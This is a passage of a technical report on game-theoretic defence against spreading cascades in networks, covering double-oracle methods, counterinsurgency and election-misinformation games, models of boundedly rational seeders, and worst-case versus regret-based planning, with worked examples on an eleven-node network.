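| Solver | Trees (600) | Random networks (1,560) | Public networks (137) |
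|---|---|---|---|
| Yasol, wasted seeds allowed | 600 | 1,354 | 105 |
| Yasol, wasted seeds forbidden | 536 | 1,397 | 106 |
| EQuIPS | 536 | 1,292 | 111 |
| Basic method of Baggio and co-authors | 460 | 1,292 | 120 |

Yasol solved every tree in under five minutes when the model allowed the seeder to waste seeds on vaccinated nodes. Forbidding this describes the game more directly, but it makes the seeder's options depend on the vaccination, so the solver can't use some of its bounds. The specialised method solved the most instances on the public networks.

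The comparison somewhat favours the general solver. Hartisch and Lorenz deliberately left out the faster, more specialised versions of the method that Baggio and co-authors also published, and the basic version had to run with older optimisation software because its code is old. Still, a defender can now solve many instances of a Σ₃-complete game exactly without designing an algorithm for it.

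## Randomised protection and the double-oracle method

The multilevel game assumes that the seeder sees every vaccination before choosing seeds. This is realistic if protection is visible, as when a platform suspends an account, but a patched computer may look just like an unpatched one. When protection is hidden, the defender can draw it at random from a probability distribution over possible protections, called a mixed strategy. The seeder may know the probabilities but has to place the seeds without knowing which nodes are protected, and a seed on a protected node fails.

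### Why hiding the draw helps

Suppose a network consists of two separate stars of ten nodes each. The defender removes one node and the seeder infects one. A seeder who sees the removal seeds the other star and infects all ten of its nodes. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which centre to remove and hides the result, the seeder's best choice is a leaf. Half the time the leaf's star is intact and all ten of its nodes are infected. Otherwise only the leaf is infected, so the average is 5.5.

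The gain is smaller in the eleven-node network from the start of the report, which has six fully linked nodes and a star with a centre and four leaves. The six linked nodes are interchangeable, as are the leaves, so each side can pick at random within a group. The table gives the expected number of infected nodes.

| The defender removes | Seed on one of the six | Seed on the star's centre | Seed on a leaf |
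|---|---|---|---|
| one of the six at random | 25/6 | 5 | 5 |
| the star's centre | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| a leaf at random | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The first entry is 25/6 because the seed fails with probability 1/6 and otherwise infects five nodes.

Let q be the probability that the defender removes the star's centre, and suppose it otherwise removes a random one of the six. A seed among the six then infects 25/6 + 11q/6 nodes on average, and a seed on a leaf infects 5 − 4q. Raising q makes the star safer and the six less safe, so the best q makes these two averages equal. This gives q = 1/7 and an expected damage of 31/7 (about 4.43), compared with 5 when the seeder sees the removal.

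This is only an average. If the defender happens to remove the centre and the seeder starts among the six, all six are infected. That could not have happened if the defender had openly removed one of the six. A defender who cares mainly about the worst outcome may therefore prefer not to randomise.

Secrecy can matter much more in other interdiction games. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) proves that when an interdictor cuts Γ links at random to reduce the flow through a network, hiding which links are cut can reduce the flow by a factor of up to Γ + 1, and that no smaller bound holds in general. For example, suppose 100 links of capacity 1 lead to a junction, and two links of unlimited capacity lead from there to the destination. If the interdictor makes one cut and the flow player sees it, at least 99 units still get through,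 because the flow player can respond to a cut in one large link by sending everything over the other. If the interdictor secretly cuts one of the large links at random, the flow player has to divide the 100 units between them in advance and loses half on average.

### Why the seeder gains nothing from seeing the probabilities

In the eleven-node game, the seeder can also randomise, starting at a random one of the six with probability 24/35 and at a random leaf with probability 11/35. The expected damage is then 31/7 if the defender removes the centre or one of the six, and about 5.06 if it removes a leaf. So the seeder can guarantee expected damage of at least 31/7 even if the defender knows these probabilities, and the defender can keep it to at most 31/7 even if the seeder knows the defender's probabilities. The expected damage is therefore also 31/7 if both choose at once and play optimally.

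The minimax theorem extends this to every finite zero-sum game. If f is the expected damage and ρ_d and ρ_a are the mixed strategies of the defender and the attacking seeder, then

$$\min_{\rho_d}\max_{\rho_a} f(\rho_d,\rho_a)=\max_{\rho_a}\min_{\rho_d} f(\rho_d,\rho_a).$$

The left side is the damage when the defender commits first to a mixed strategy, and the right side is the damage when the seeder does. Simultaneous play gives the same value. Revealing the outcome of the draw hurts the defender, but revealing the probabilities does not.

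This equivalence can fail when the players' payoffs are not exact opposites. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), by Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, gives an example with two options per player. Each pair lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In simultaneous play, the leader always does better with a, so the follower plays c and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to playing a and b with probability 1/2 each, the follower is indifferent and, under the strong tie-breaking convention, plays d, which gives the leader 2.5 on average.

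Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used software based on mixed commitment to plan patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the games behind these systems are not zero-sum, but prove that, under a mild condition on the defender's schedules, the defender's best commitment in such games is still an equilibrium strategy when both sides move simultaneously. This often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a seeder with several seeds does.

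### The double oracle, round by round

A linear program can find the best mixed strategy in a small zero-sum game. But it needs a payoff for every pair of choices, and a player who picks 50 nodes out of 1,000 has about 10⁸⁵ options. The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids most of these options. It starts with a few options for each player and solves that small game. Each player also has an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response in the full game to the other player's current mixed strategy. The method adds these responses to the small game and repeats until neither oracle finds an improvement.

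The table shows a run on the eleven-node game, with "one of the six at random" and "a leaf at random" again treated as single options. Both players start with the six.

| Round | Defender's options | Seeder's options | Value of the small game | Damage from the seeder's best response | Damage after the defender's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | six | six | 4.17 | 5 | 4.17 |
| 2 | six | six, centre | 5 | 5 | 0 |
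| 3 | six, centre | six, centre | 4.39 | 4.51 | 4.39 |
| 4 | six, centre | six, centre, leaf | 4.43 | 4.43 | 4.43 |

In round 1, the seeder does better by starting in the star. The centre and a leaf are equally good, and the oracle returns the centre. In round 2, the seeder always starts there, so the defender's best response is to remove it. In round 3, the defender removes the centre with probability 5/41, and the seeder's best response is a leaf, since a seed there infects at least the leaf itself when the centre is gone. With that option added, the small game has value 31/7 and neither side can improve. The method never adds the defender's option of removing a leaf.

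As in constraint generation, the damage from the seeder's best response is an upper bound on the true value. The last column is a lower bound, because the seeder can guarantee that much damage by playing its current strategy. The method can therefore stop early and still give a limit on how far its answer is from the optimum.

Without the grouping, the method would have to add the six nodes one at a time. If the defender never removes one of them, the seeder can start there and infect at least five nodes, so randomising over fewer than six achieves nothing. The optimal strategy also needs the option of removing the centre. Because the method adds at most one new removal per round, it takes at least seven rounds.

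Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, explain that the method always terminates because every round except the last adds a new option for at least one player, and the number of options is finite. They report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even for huge games, but they construct games in which the number of rounds is exponential in the size of the game's description.

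In one of these games, both players name a number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly 1. Both players should name n − 1. But the best response to a strategy whose highest number is m is never above m + 1, so the highest number rises by at most 1 per round, and the method needs about n rounds from a typical random start. A game description with about k states can encode n = 2^k numbers. Nobody has shown that cascade games need this many rounds, but nothing in the method rules it out.

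Researchers still use the double oracle for games with too many options to list. *Competitive Influence Maximization* (2019) applies it to rival campaigns dividing their budgets, and *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies it to a game where defenders choose which parts of a network to observe.

### Winning over local leaders

Tsai and colleagues extended the double-oracle method to cascades in their counterinsurgency model. Both sides seed rival cascades among local leaders and split ties evenly. Military teams repeat their visits every day, week or month, so the defender can draw a new set of leaders from the mixed strategy each time. A battalion in Afghanistan has 5 to 30 teams for a network of 300 to 500 leaders.

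If the defender chooses seed set y with probability p_y, and σ(c, y) is the expected number of leaders won by an insurgent who chooses seed set c, the linear program for the small game is

$$\max_{p,P}\ P\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\le -\sum_y p_y\,\sigma(c,y)\ \text{ for every } c,\qquad \sum_y p_y=1,\quad p_y\ge 0.$$

P is the defender's guaranteed payoff, which is negative because the payoff is minus the number of leaders lost. Computing σ exactly is #P-hard, as in a cascade with a single seeder, so each entry requires thousands of simulations. This is another reason to include as few options as possible in the small game.

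Tsai and colleagues tested four kinds of oracle, which they could combine freely because the two players don't need to use the same one.

The exact oracle tries every possible seed set and simulates each against the opponent's mixed strategy. The greedy oracle adds one node at a time and keeps the usual 1 − 1/e guarantee for both players, provided both cascades have the same transmission probability on each edge.

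The shortest-path oracle, LSMI (local shortest-paths for multiple influencers), is also greedy but replaces the simulations with a quick estimate. For each node, it considers only seeds with a path to the node whose probability is above a small cutoff. It processes these seeds in order of distance, since the nearer cascade arrives first. Suppose every edge transmits with probability 0.3, and a node is one step from a defender's seed and two steps from an insurgent's. The insurgent wins the node only if the defender's attempt fails and both steps of the insurgent's path succeed, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063.

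The PageRank oracle ranks nodes by how well connected they are, giving more weight to links from other highly ranked nodes. It doesn't estimate the spread. The insurgent ignores the defender and takes the highest-ranked nodes, while the defender takes the highest-ranked neighbours of the insurgent's seeds.

### What the oracles could solve

The next table shows roughly the largest network each combination could solve in 20 minutes, in tests on Barabási–Albert graphs. The linear program with the full payoff table could solve networks of only 11 or 12 nodes.

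| Defender's oracle | Seeder's oracle | Nodes | Seeds per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | exact | 15 | 3 |
| greedy | exact | 20 | 3 |
| LSMI | exact | 20 | 3 |
| PageRank | exact | 40 | 3 |
| greedy | greedy | 100 | 3 |
| LSMI | greedy | 100–200 | 3 |
| PageRank | greedy | 200–300 | 3 |
| LSMI | LSMI | 450 | 20 |
| LSMI | PageRank | 700 | 20 |
| PageRank | LSMI | over 1,000 | 20 |
| PageRank | PageRank | over 1,000 | 20 |

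Combinations with an exact oracle for the seeder handled at most 40 nodes, however fast the defender's oracle was. Only combinations of two heuristic oracles handled problems as large as the one a battalion faces.

On a 73-node network based on data from one Afghan district, all the methods that finished in time protected about equally well. The network has seven villages and a cluster of district leaders, with many fully connected groups. The PageRank defence concentrated on two well-connected district leaders and one ordinary member of the largest village. The LSMI defence concentrated on the insurgent's likely seeds, because a defender who picks the same node as the insurgent has an even chance of taking it over before it spreads anything. At low transmission probabilities, the LSMI defence randomised over many more nodes, since most of the insurgent's payoff then comes from the seeds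 themselves.

The results were similar on synthetic networks that linked several districts of 70 nodes through their leaders, with three seeds per side for each district. The LSMI defences were very slightly better than the PageRank ones.

On Barabási–Albert graphs, the PageRank defence did much worse. It selects only from neighbours of the insurgent's seeds, which works well in a tightly linked village, where the same few people are next to almost every likely seed. In a sparser network, a well-connected neighbour may have little influence over the parts of the network the seed can reach. Using PageRank for the seeder instead did less harm in these tests. When combined with LSMI for the defender, it was nearly as good as using LSMI for both, and it scaled to larger networks.

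Tsai, Weller and Tambe, in *Analysis of Heuristic Techniques for Controlling Contagion*, varied the network size and transmission probability with ten seeds per side. At an average transmission probability of 0.3, two LSMI oracles kept finding new responses to each other because the insurgent could move to parts of the network that the defender had not covered. PageRank oracles finished sooner because they often produced no new seed sets in response to new strategies, so a quick finish isn't a sign of a good strategy here. Even so, every combination of the two heuristics lowered the insurgent's payoff by at least 30 to 40 per cent compared with no defence. The insurgent in these tests was greedy, though, and an optimal one might have done better.

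### A guarantee for an approximate defender

The greedy oracle may miss the defender's best response, but the final strategy still has a guarantee if the seeder's oracle is exact. Let v be the expected number of nodes that the seeder does not win, and V* its value when both sides play optimally. Suppose the defender's oracle always saves at least a fraction α of what the best response would save. Write A(ρ_a) for the oracle's response to ρ_a and B(ρ_a) for the best response. If the method stops at ρ_d and ρ_a, and ρ_d* is an optimal defence, then

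$$v(\rho_d,\rho_a)\ \ge\ v(A(\rho_a),\rho_a)\ \ge\ \alpha\,v(B(\rho_a),\rho_a)\ \ge\ \alpha\,v(\rho_d^*,\rho_a)\ \ge\ \alpha V^*.$$

The first inequality holds because the method stops only when the oracle's response is no better than the current defence. The second is the oracle's guarantee. The third holds because a best response does at least as well as the optimal defence, and the last because the optimal defence saves at least V* against any attack. Since the seeder's oracle is exact, no attack on ρ_d does more damage than ρ_a. The defence therefore saves at least αV* nodes on average, whatever the seeder does.

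Tsai and colleagues prove the same chain of inequalities, but the guarantee makes no sense for their payoff, which they define as minus the number of infections. If the best response leaves 10 nodes infected, its payoff is −10. An oracle with a payoff of at least 0.63 × (−10) would have to leave at most 6.3 nodes infected, which is fewer than the best response leaves.

Counting saved nodes fixes the problem without changing the game, since it only adds a constant, the number of nodes in the network, to the defender's payoff. The greedy ratio still holds because it applies to the extra nodes the defence saves, and adding the nodes that would have escaped anyway can only improve it.

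But an approximation ratio for saved nodes gives only a weak bound on infections. If the optimal defence of a 100-node network loses 10 nodes, the greedy method is guaranteed to save 63 per cent of the other 90, or about 57. The seeder could then infect 43, more than four times the optimum.

If the seeder's oracle is also greedy, the last step of the argument fails, because the method may stop while a more damaging attack exists. Suppose it stops at a damage of 50 on the same network. The greedy seeder has found at least 63 per cent of the worst damage, so the worst case could be as high as 79. If the method stops at 64 or more, the bound doesn't rule out losing all 100. The seeder's ratio applies to infections and the defender's to saved nodes, so the two can't just be multiplied. LSMI and PageRank have no such ratios.

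The defender needs an oracle whose response leaves at most β ≥ 1 times as many infections as the best response. Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, show how to use such an oracle when the opponent has few enough options to list, as a seeder with a single seed does. One of their methods puts a weight on each of the opponent's options. It repeatedly uses the oracle to find a response to the weighted mix, then shifts weight towards the options that did well against that response. A suitable average of the responses is a mixed strategy whose expected number of infections is at most about β times the value of the game. But the greedy algorithm's approximation ratio for saved nodes doesn't guarantee the bound on infections that this method requires.

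### Defending an election

Wilder and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation*, found another way to limit the damage itself. In their game, an attacker places a false story on up to k_a advertising channels, and a defender protects up to k_d channels, for instance by labelling the story as false. The story reaches a voter v through channel u with probability p_uv and changes that person's vote. Protecting the channel makes the voter immune with probability q_uv. The expected number of votes changed is

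$$f(S_d,S_a)=\sum_v \theta_v \prod_{u\in S_d}(1-q_{uv})\Big(1-\prod_{u\in S_a}(1-p_{uv})\Big),$$

where S_d and S_a are the chosen channels and θ_v is 1 if the voter initially supports the candidate whom the attacker opposes, and 0 otherwise. The story does not pass from voter to voter, so this is a cascade that stops after one step.

If each voter uses only one channel, the total damage is the sum of the damage through each channel, and each side's best response is to choose the channels with the most at stake. Both sides can then repeatedly respond to the other's past choices, with small random disturbances, and the average of their choices approaches an equilibrium. For 500 voters, budgets of 20 channels and an error of at most five votes, 800,000 rounds are proven to be enough, and each round takes little more computation than sorting a list.

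When channels overlap, finding the best defence is APX-hard, so no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. Wilder and Vorobeychik simplify the attacker's side by tracking only the probability that the attacker uses each channel. In each round, the defender responds greedily to these probabilities, and the attacker shifts probability towards channels that would have changed more votes against that response.

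The defender's greedy response is guaranteed to save a fraction of the votes that the best response would save, but this does not limit the votes lost. Wilder and Vorobeychik solve this by giving the defender more channels. Each greedy choice closes at least 1/k_d of the remaining gap to the best response with k_d channels. After k_d ln(n/ε) choices, a gap that started at no more than n votes is at most ε. The resulting mixed strategy loses at most twice as many votes as the optimal one with the original budget, plus a small error. For 500 voters and an error of one vote, the defender needs more than six times as many channels.

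This enlargement was unnecessary in their experiments on Yahoo advertising data, with 100 overlapping channels and 500 voters. Using the original budget, they computed each side's exact best response to the other's final strategy, which gives upper and lower bounds on the optimal value, as in the double oracle. On average the defence was less than 6 per cent from optimal in every setting. The method therefore did much better in these tests than its general guarantee requires, at least for a spread of one step.

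Using more channels helped the defender most when the attacker also used many. An attacker who uses only a few is harder to catch, and even a large defence budget then makes little difference.

The attacker's payoff barely changed when the defender knew only the probabilities of voters' initial preferences, even if the attacker knew the preferences exactly. But when the defender's estimate of the preferences could be wrong in the most harmful way, the damage grew in proportion to the number of voters misjudged.

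Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, gives a related guarantee for games in which one player maximises a submodular function. The method finds a mixed strategy for that player worth at least (1 − 1/e)², or about 40 per cent, of the optimum, and needs only a weakened best-response oracle for the opponent. Here too the guarantee is for the maximising player, so a defender who applies it to the number of nodes saved cannot expect the same ratio for the number infected.

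## Which seeder to defend against

Most of the defences so far assume that the seeder finds the most damaging attack available, or comes close to it. A real attacker may choose seeds carelessly, misjudge the network, or know it better than the defender does. Under each of these assumptions, the defender has a different quantity to minimise and sometimes a different node to remove.

### Four attackers

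Let F(D) be the list of seed sets that the seeder can still choose after the defender removes the nodes in D. Against a worst-case seeder, the defender minimises the largest spread on that list, as in the basic problem that Jia and colleagues study:

$$\min_D\ \max_{S\in F(D)}\ \text{spread}(S\mid D).$$

A random seeder picks every set on the list with equal probability, so the defender minimises the average:

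$$\min_D\ \frac{1}{|F(D)|}\sum_{S\in F(D)}\text{spread}(S\mid D).$$

An outbreak in which nature picks the starting nodes from a fixed probability distribution is more like an accident than an attack. According to Tsai and colleagues, games about inoculating a network usually assume this kind of outbreak.

A boundedly rational seeder favours damaging seeds but makes mistakes. The usual model is quantal response, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its payoff:

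$$q_\lambda(S\mid D)=\frac{e^{\lambda\,\text{spread}(S\mid D)}}{\sum_{S'\in F(D)}e^{\lambda\,\text{spread}(S'\mid D)}},\qquad \min_D\ \sum_{S\in F(D)} q_\lambda(S\mid D)\,\text{spread}(S\mid D).$$

The parameter λ ≥ 0 measures how strongly the seeder responds to differences in spread. If one seed set infects one more node than another, the seeder is e^λ times as likely to choose the first. The seeder chooses at random when λ = 0 and approaches the worst-case seeder as λ grows without limit.

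Finally, the defender may not know which kind of seeder it faces. Suppose type t has probability P_t and its own rule q_t for choosing seeds, and perhaps its own budget or network. The defender then minimises the average over types:

$$\min_D\ \sum_t P_t\sum_{S\in F_t(D)} q_t(S\mid D)\,\text{spread}_t(S\mid D).$$

A random or quantal seeder never does more damage on average than a worst-case seeder with the same budget. A defender who plans for a weaker seeder therefore gives up some protection against the worst case in the hope of doing better against more likely attacks.

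### The eleven-node network with weaker seeders

In the network of six fully linked nodes and a separate star with four leaves, the defender openly removes one node, and the seeder then infects one of the other ten. If the defender removes the star's centre, a seed among the six infects 6 nodes and a seed on a leaf infects 1, so a random seeder infects an average of (6 × 6 + 4 × 1)/10 = 4 nodes. If the defender removes one of the six instead, every seed infects 5.

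| The defender removes | Random seeder (λ = 0) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of the six | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| the star's centre | 4 | 4.56 | 5.74 | 6 |
| a leaf of the star | 5.2 | 5.29 | 5.61 | 6 |

Removing the centre is the best defence against the random seeder, leaving 4 nodes infected compared with 5 if the defender removes one of the six. Removing one of the six is best in the worst case, leaving 5 infected compared with 6 if the defender removes the centre.

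For a quantal seeder, the average damage after removing the centre is

$$\frac{36e^{5\lambda}+4}{6e^{5\lambda}+4},$$

which equals 5 when e^(5λ) = 8/3, so the best removal changes at λ = ln(8/3)/5, or about 0.20. At that point the seeder starts among the six 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a random seeder. A fairly mild preference for damaging seeds is enough to change the answer.

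The value 0.20 means little outside this network, because the effect of λ depends on the size of the differences in spread. Suppose the network instead consists of 101 fully linked nodes and a star of 100. If the defender removes the star's centre, a seed among the linked nodes infects 100 more nodes than a seed on a leaf. A seeder with λ = 0.20 is then e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely to choose a given linked node as a given leaf. That seeder is nearly perfect here, though it is careless on the small network.

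Quantal response also depends on what counts as a separate option. If the seeder sees the six linked nodes as one option and the leaves as another, the switch comes at λ = ln(4)/5, or about 0.28. With several seeds, the formula has a term for every possible seed set, and each term requires that set's spread, so evaluating even one defence exactly becomes impractical.

### Evidence about human attackers

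Most evidence on quantal response comes from security games in which an attacker picks a single target and the defender covers targets with known probabilities. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest experiment discussed here, in which 547 people played 11,102 games. Players saw each target's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded, then chose one target to attack.

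Plain quantal response predicted their choices poorly. For 100 sets of payoffs, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the predicted distribution of attacks was statistically compatible with the observed one, and it was in only 8 per cent of them. A modified model did much better, at 51 per cent. It keeps the exponential formula but replaces the expected payoff of target t with a weighted sum,

$$w_1x_t+w_2R_t+w_3P_t,$$

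where x_t is the probability of a guard, R_t the reward and P_t the penalty. The fitted weights were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Ten more percentage points of guard coverage therefore reduced the odds of an attack on a target, relative to the other targets, by more than 60 per cent. The players seem to have weighed the three numbers separately instead of computing an expected value. Even this model failed the test for about half of the payoff sets.

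An imperfect model can still be useful for planning. Nguyen and colleagues compared the defence based on their modified model with MATCH, a method that Pita, John and colleagues proposed in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. MATCH limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss, without predicting the mistakes. It had earlier beaten defences based on plain quantal response. Against online workers, the modified model did significantly better than MATCH on 13 of 22 payoff sets and significantly worse on one. Its lead narrowed to 5 against 3 when MATCH also used the weighted sum and a carefully chosen multiple. The researchers had picked the 22 sets partly because the methods recommended different defences for them, so these counts don't show how often the choice of method matters in general.

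They also tested 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. The experts were closer to perfect rationality than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. These values are in the units of the game's payoffs, so they can't be compared with the 0.20 above. Still, the defence based on the modified model beat a defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker on all 22 payoff sets, and the difference was significant on 19 of them. Its advantage over MATCH was smaller, with 6 significant wins and 3 losses.

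A model's predictive accuracy only partly determines how well it guides a defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) used the same human data to train attacker models directly to maximise the defender's payoff, instead of first fitting them to the attacks and then optimising the defence. The direct approach usually gave better defences, by up to 33 per cent, but it did worse in the eight-target game with fewer than ten training games. The paper also notes that the models leave out some influences on the players, such as a target's position on the screen and learning from one game to the next.

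None of this evidence concerns cascades. The players could read every payoff on the screen, whereas a seeder has to estimate how far an infection will spread. Someone who always seeds the accounts with the most followers errs systematically, which random noise around the true spread describes poorly. Software that selects seeds, as it might on a network of AI agents, could err in other ways. The closest network model is in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (2023), where an attacker moves through a network and makes a quantal choice at each step. Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to a quantal choice among whole paths. Finding the best defence is NP-hard even in this model, and the attacker chooses a route rather than the starting point of an infection.

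Another difficulty is that some of the advantage of quantal models comes from payoffs that are not zero-sum. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a 16-node network protected by decoys. The standard defence left the attacker indifferent between five servers, on the assumption that it would attack one the defender preferred. A quantal attacker divides its attacks equally among the five, which added about half a point to the defender's loss of 77. With an older scoring system for the same software flaws, it added about 17 points. A defence planned for a quantal attacker did better than the standard one for every combination of assumed and true λ tested, but with the newer scoring system it reduced the loss by only 0.19 points on average.

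Tie-breaking makes no difference in a zero-sum cascade game, so this loss doesn't arise. MATCH also adds nothing there if it measures the attacker's payoff correctly, because an attacker's mistake never hurts the defender. The only possible benefit left is the gain from exploiting such mistakes. The abstract of *Beyond Best Response* reports gains of 46 to 175 per cent, but these come from a separate set of tests with different payoffs. They are hard to reconcile with the main comparison on the 16-node network, where the gains were between 0.03 and 0.49 points.

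### When the seeder knows the network better

Instead of making mistakes, a seeder may know more than the defender. Tsai, Qian and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian security games for controlling contagion*, extend the counterinsurgency game to a case where the defender is a foreign peacekeeping force. The insurgents know the true local social network, while the defender knows only a list of possible networks and the probability of each. Both sides still start rival cascades and choose their seeds at the same time.

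Each possible network is a type of insurgent. The defender has to choose one mixed strategy ρ_d for all of them, but the insurgents can choose a different seed set for each. If σ_t(S, ρ_d) is the expected number of people they win on network t, the defender's problem is

$$\min_{\rho_d}\ \sum_t P_t\ \max_S\ \sigma_t(S,\rho_d).$$

The number of types doubles with each uncertain link. If six links are uncertain, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible networks, and the double-oracle method has to compute a best response for each one in every round.

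Ignoring the uncertainty can lead to very large losses in theory. Suppose the insurgents start at a leader A, who influences a group of 100 people through C and may also influence a group of 1,000 through B. A defender who assumes that the link from A to B doesn't exist protects C, and loses the larger group if it does. Assuming that the link exists leads the defender to protect B instead, needlessly losing the smaller group if the assumption is wrong. Enlarging the groups can make either loss arbitrarily large. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion Under Asymmetric Information* (2013), an earlier version of the same work, also proves that computing the effect of one extra link on the spread is #P-hard. If it were easy, one could compute the exact spread in any network by building it link by link and adding up the effects, but computing the exact spread is already known to be #P-hard.

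In experiments, however, simple strategies did almost as well as the optimal one. Most tests used networks of 40 nodes with two seeds per side. The simplest method picked one possible network, either at random or because it was the most probable, and solved the game as if it were the true network. Another solved the game for a few randomly chosen networks. The most sophisticated method grouped networks whose nodes had similar PageRank scores and used one network from each group. On networks with hubs and on small-world networks, the strategy for a single network was close to optimal, even when 64 networks were possible.

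The hardest cases were networks of dense communities with few links between them, where the defender did not know which people were especially well connected. The samples still came within 10 per cent of the optimum, and the grouped version generally within 5 per cent. But this is weak evidence for the shortcuts, because even the optimal strategy beat a randomly chosen one by only about 10 per cent. In the other tests, most of the defender's possible choices did clearly worse, so the good results there were not just due to the game being easy.

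Tsai, Qian and colleagues tried more than 200 variations, including real social networks from Indian villages with 80 to 100 people. Two to five sampled networks were usually enough. They found that the best strategies for different versions of a network tend to share a core of nodes. Sampling so few networks fails when the strategies don't share a core, as in an artificial network of equal communities where the influential person is different in every version and the best strategy for one version is the worst for all the others.

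Both outcomes can occur in the eleven-node network if the defender is unsure whether the star's centre has a link to node a, one of the six. Removing node a limits the worst case to 5 infected nodes whether or not the link exists. A defender who plans only for the network with the link will remove node a, but one who plans only for the network without it sees no difference between the six and may remove another. If the link exists, the seeder can then infect all ten remaining nodes.

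These experiments tested a defender who ignores most of a correct probability distribution. They don't show what happens when the distribution is wrong, for instance because the defender has never heard of a group of insurgents. Simple methods can also do worse with other kinds of uncertainty. According to the earlier version of the paper, they fell short of the optimum in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, where the defender doesn't know the attackers' payoffs.

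Sometimes the expected damage can be calculated without considering each type separately. In the election game of Wilder and Vorobeychik, if both sides know only the joint distribution of voters' preferences, the expected damage depends only on each voter's own probability of supporting the targeted candidate. Correlations between voters don't matter because the damage is a sum over voters. Uncertain links usually don't allow this simplification, since an infection needs every link on a route, and its chance of getting through depends on how likely those links are to exist together.

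### The price of planning for the worst

Worst-case planning needs no model of how the seeder chooses. If the defender removes one of the six in the original network, no seeder with one seed can infect more than 5 nodes. This guarantee is especially useful against attackers who adapt. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for engineering failures are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists gather information and compare options before they act. In the eleven-node network, a defender who relied on a record of randomly placed infections would remove the star's centre, which is the wrong choice against a seeder who adapts.

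Even without a cascade, the best use of a defense budget can depend on whether the threat is random or strategic. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solve a model in which a defender divides a limited resource among sites. The defender should concentrate the resource where it has the greatest effect when facing chance events, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing a strategic attacker. Dividing it in proportion to risk, a common practice, is not optimal in either case.

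The guarantee covers every way of choosing seeds, but it holds only if the defender has the right network, transmission probabilities and seeder budget. If the seeder in the eleven-node network has two seeds instead of one, removing one of the six leaves 10 nodes infected, because the seeder puts one seed in each group. Removing the star's centre leaves only 7 infected. A defender who plans for the worst case but assumes a single seed therefore removes the wrong node.

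Defending against the worst case can also use up the budget on an attack that nobody will make. In the larger network, with 101 linked nodes and a star of 100, removing a linked node limits the worst case to 100 infected nodes, while removing the star's centre limits it to 101. Against a random seeder, an average of 100 nodes are infected if a linked node is removed and 51.5 if the star's centre is removed. The worst-case defence therefore saves one node against a perfect seeder but lets 48.5 more be infected on average against a random one.

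One way to weigh these two errors is regret, the difference between the damage a defence allows against some attacker and the least damage that any defence would have allowed against the same attacker. If D(x, t) is the damage from attacker t after removal x, the defender solves

$$\min_x\ \max_t\ \Big[D(x,t)-\min_{x'}D(x',t)\Big].$$

In the larger network, removing the centre has a maximum regret of 1 and removing a linked node has 48.5, so removing the centre is clearly better by this criterion. In the eleven-node network, both removals have a maximum regret of 1, and the defender can toss a coin to choose between them. Even if the seeder sees the result, the average damage is 4.5 from a random seeder and 5.5 in the worst case, each half a node above the best possible.

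Another compromise gives weight p to the worst case and 1 − p to the random average. In the eleven-node network, removing the centre scores 6p + 4(1 − p) and removing one of the six scores 5, so the defender should switch from the centre to one of the six when p passes 1/2. In the larger network the switch comes only at about 0.98, so if p is the probability that the seeder is perfect, the defender must be almost certain of it before planning for the worst case is the better choice. A defender who can't estimate p can instead set a limit on the worst case and minimise the average subject to it. In the larger network, raising that limit from 100 infected to 101 is enough to allow the better average.

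The defender can also assume only that the seeder's type lies in a range, for example λ between 0 and 0.5. The best choice then still depends on whether the defender minimises the largest average damage or the maximum regret. In the eleven-node network, the largest average damage over this range is 5 if the defender removes one of the six and 5.74 if it removes the centre, so removing one of the six is safer. But the maximum regret is 1 if it removes one of the six and 0.74 if it removes the centre, so a defender who minimises regret removes the centre.

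Rahman and colleagues compared defences for λ from 0.5 to 50 and found little difference between them. One defence minimised the average loss over the range, and another approximately minimised the largest loss. The two performed almost identically, and neither beat a defence planned for λ = 2 alone by more than about a tenth of a point. All the defences protected nearly the same machines, unlike the two removals in the eleven-node network, which protect different groups.

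## Filters and monitors instead of removal

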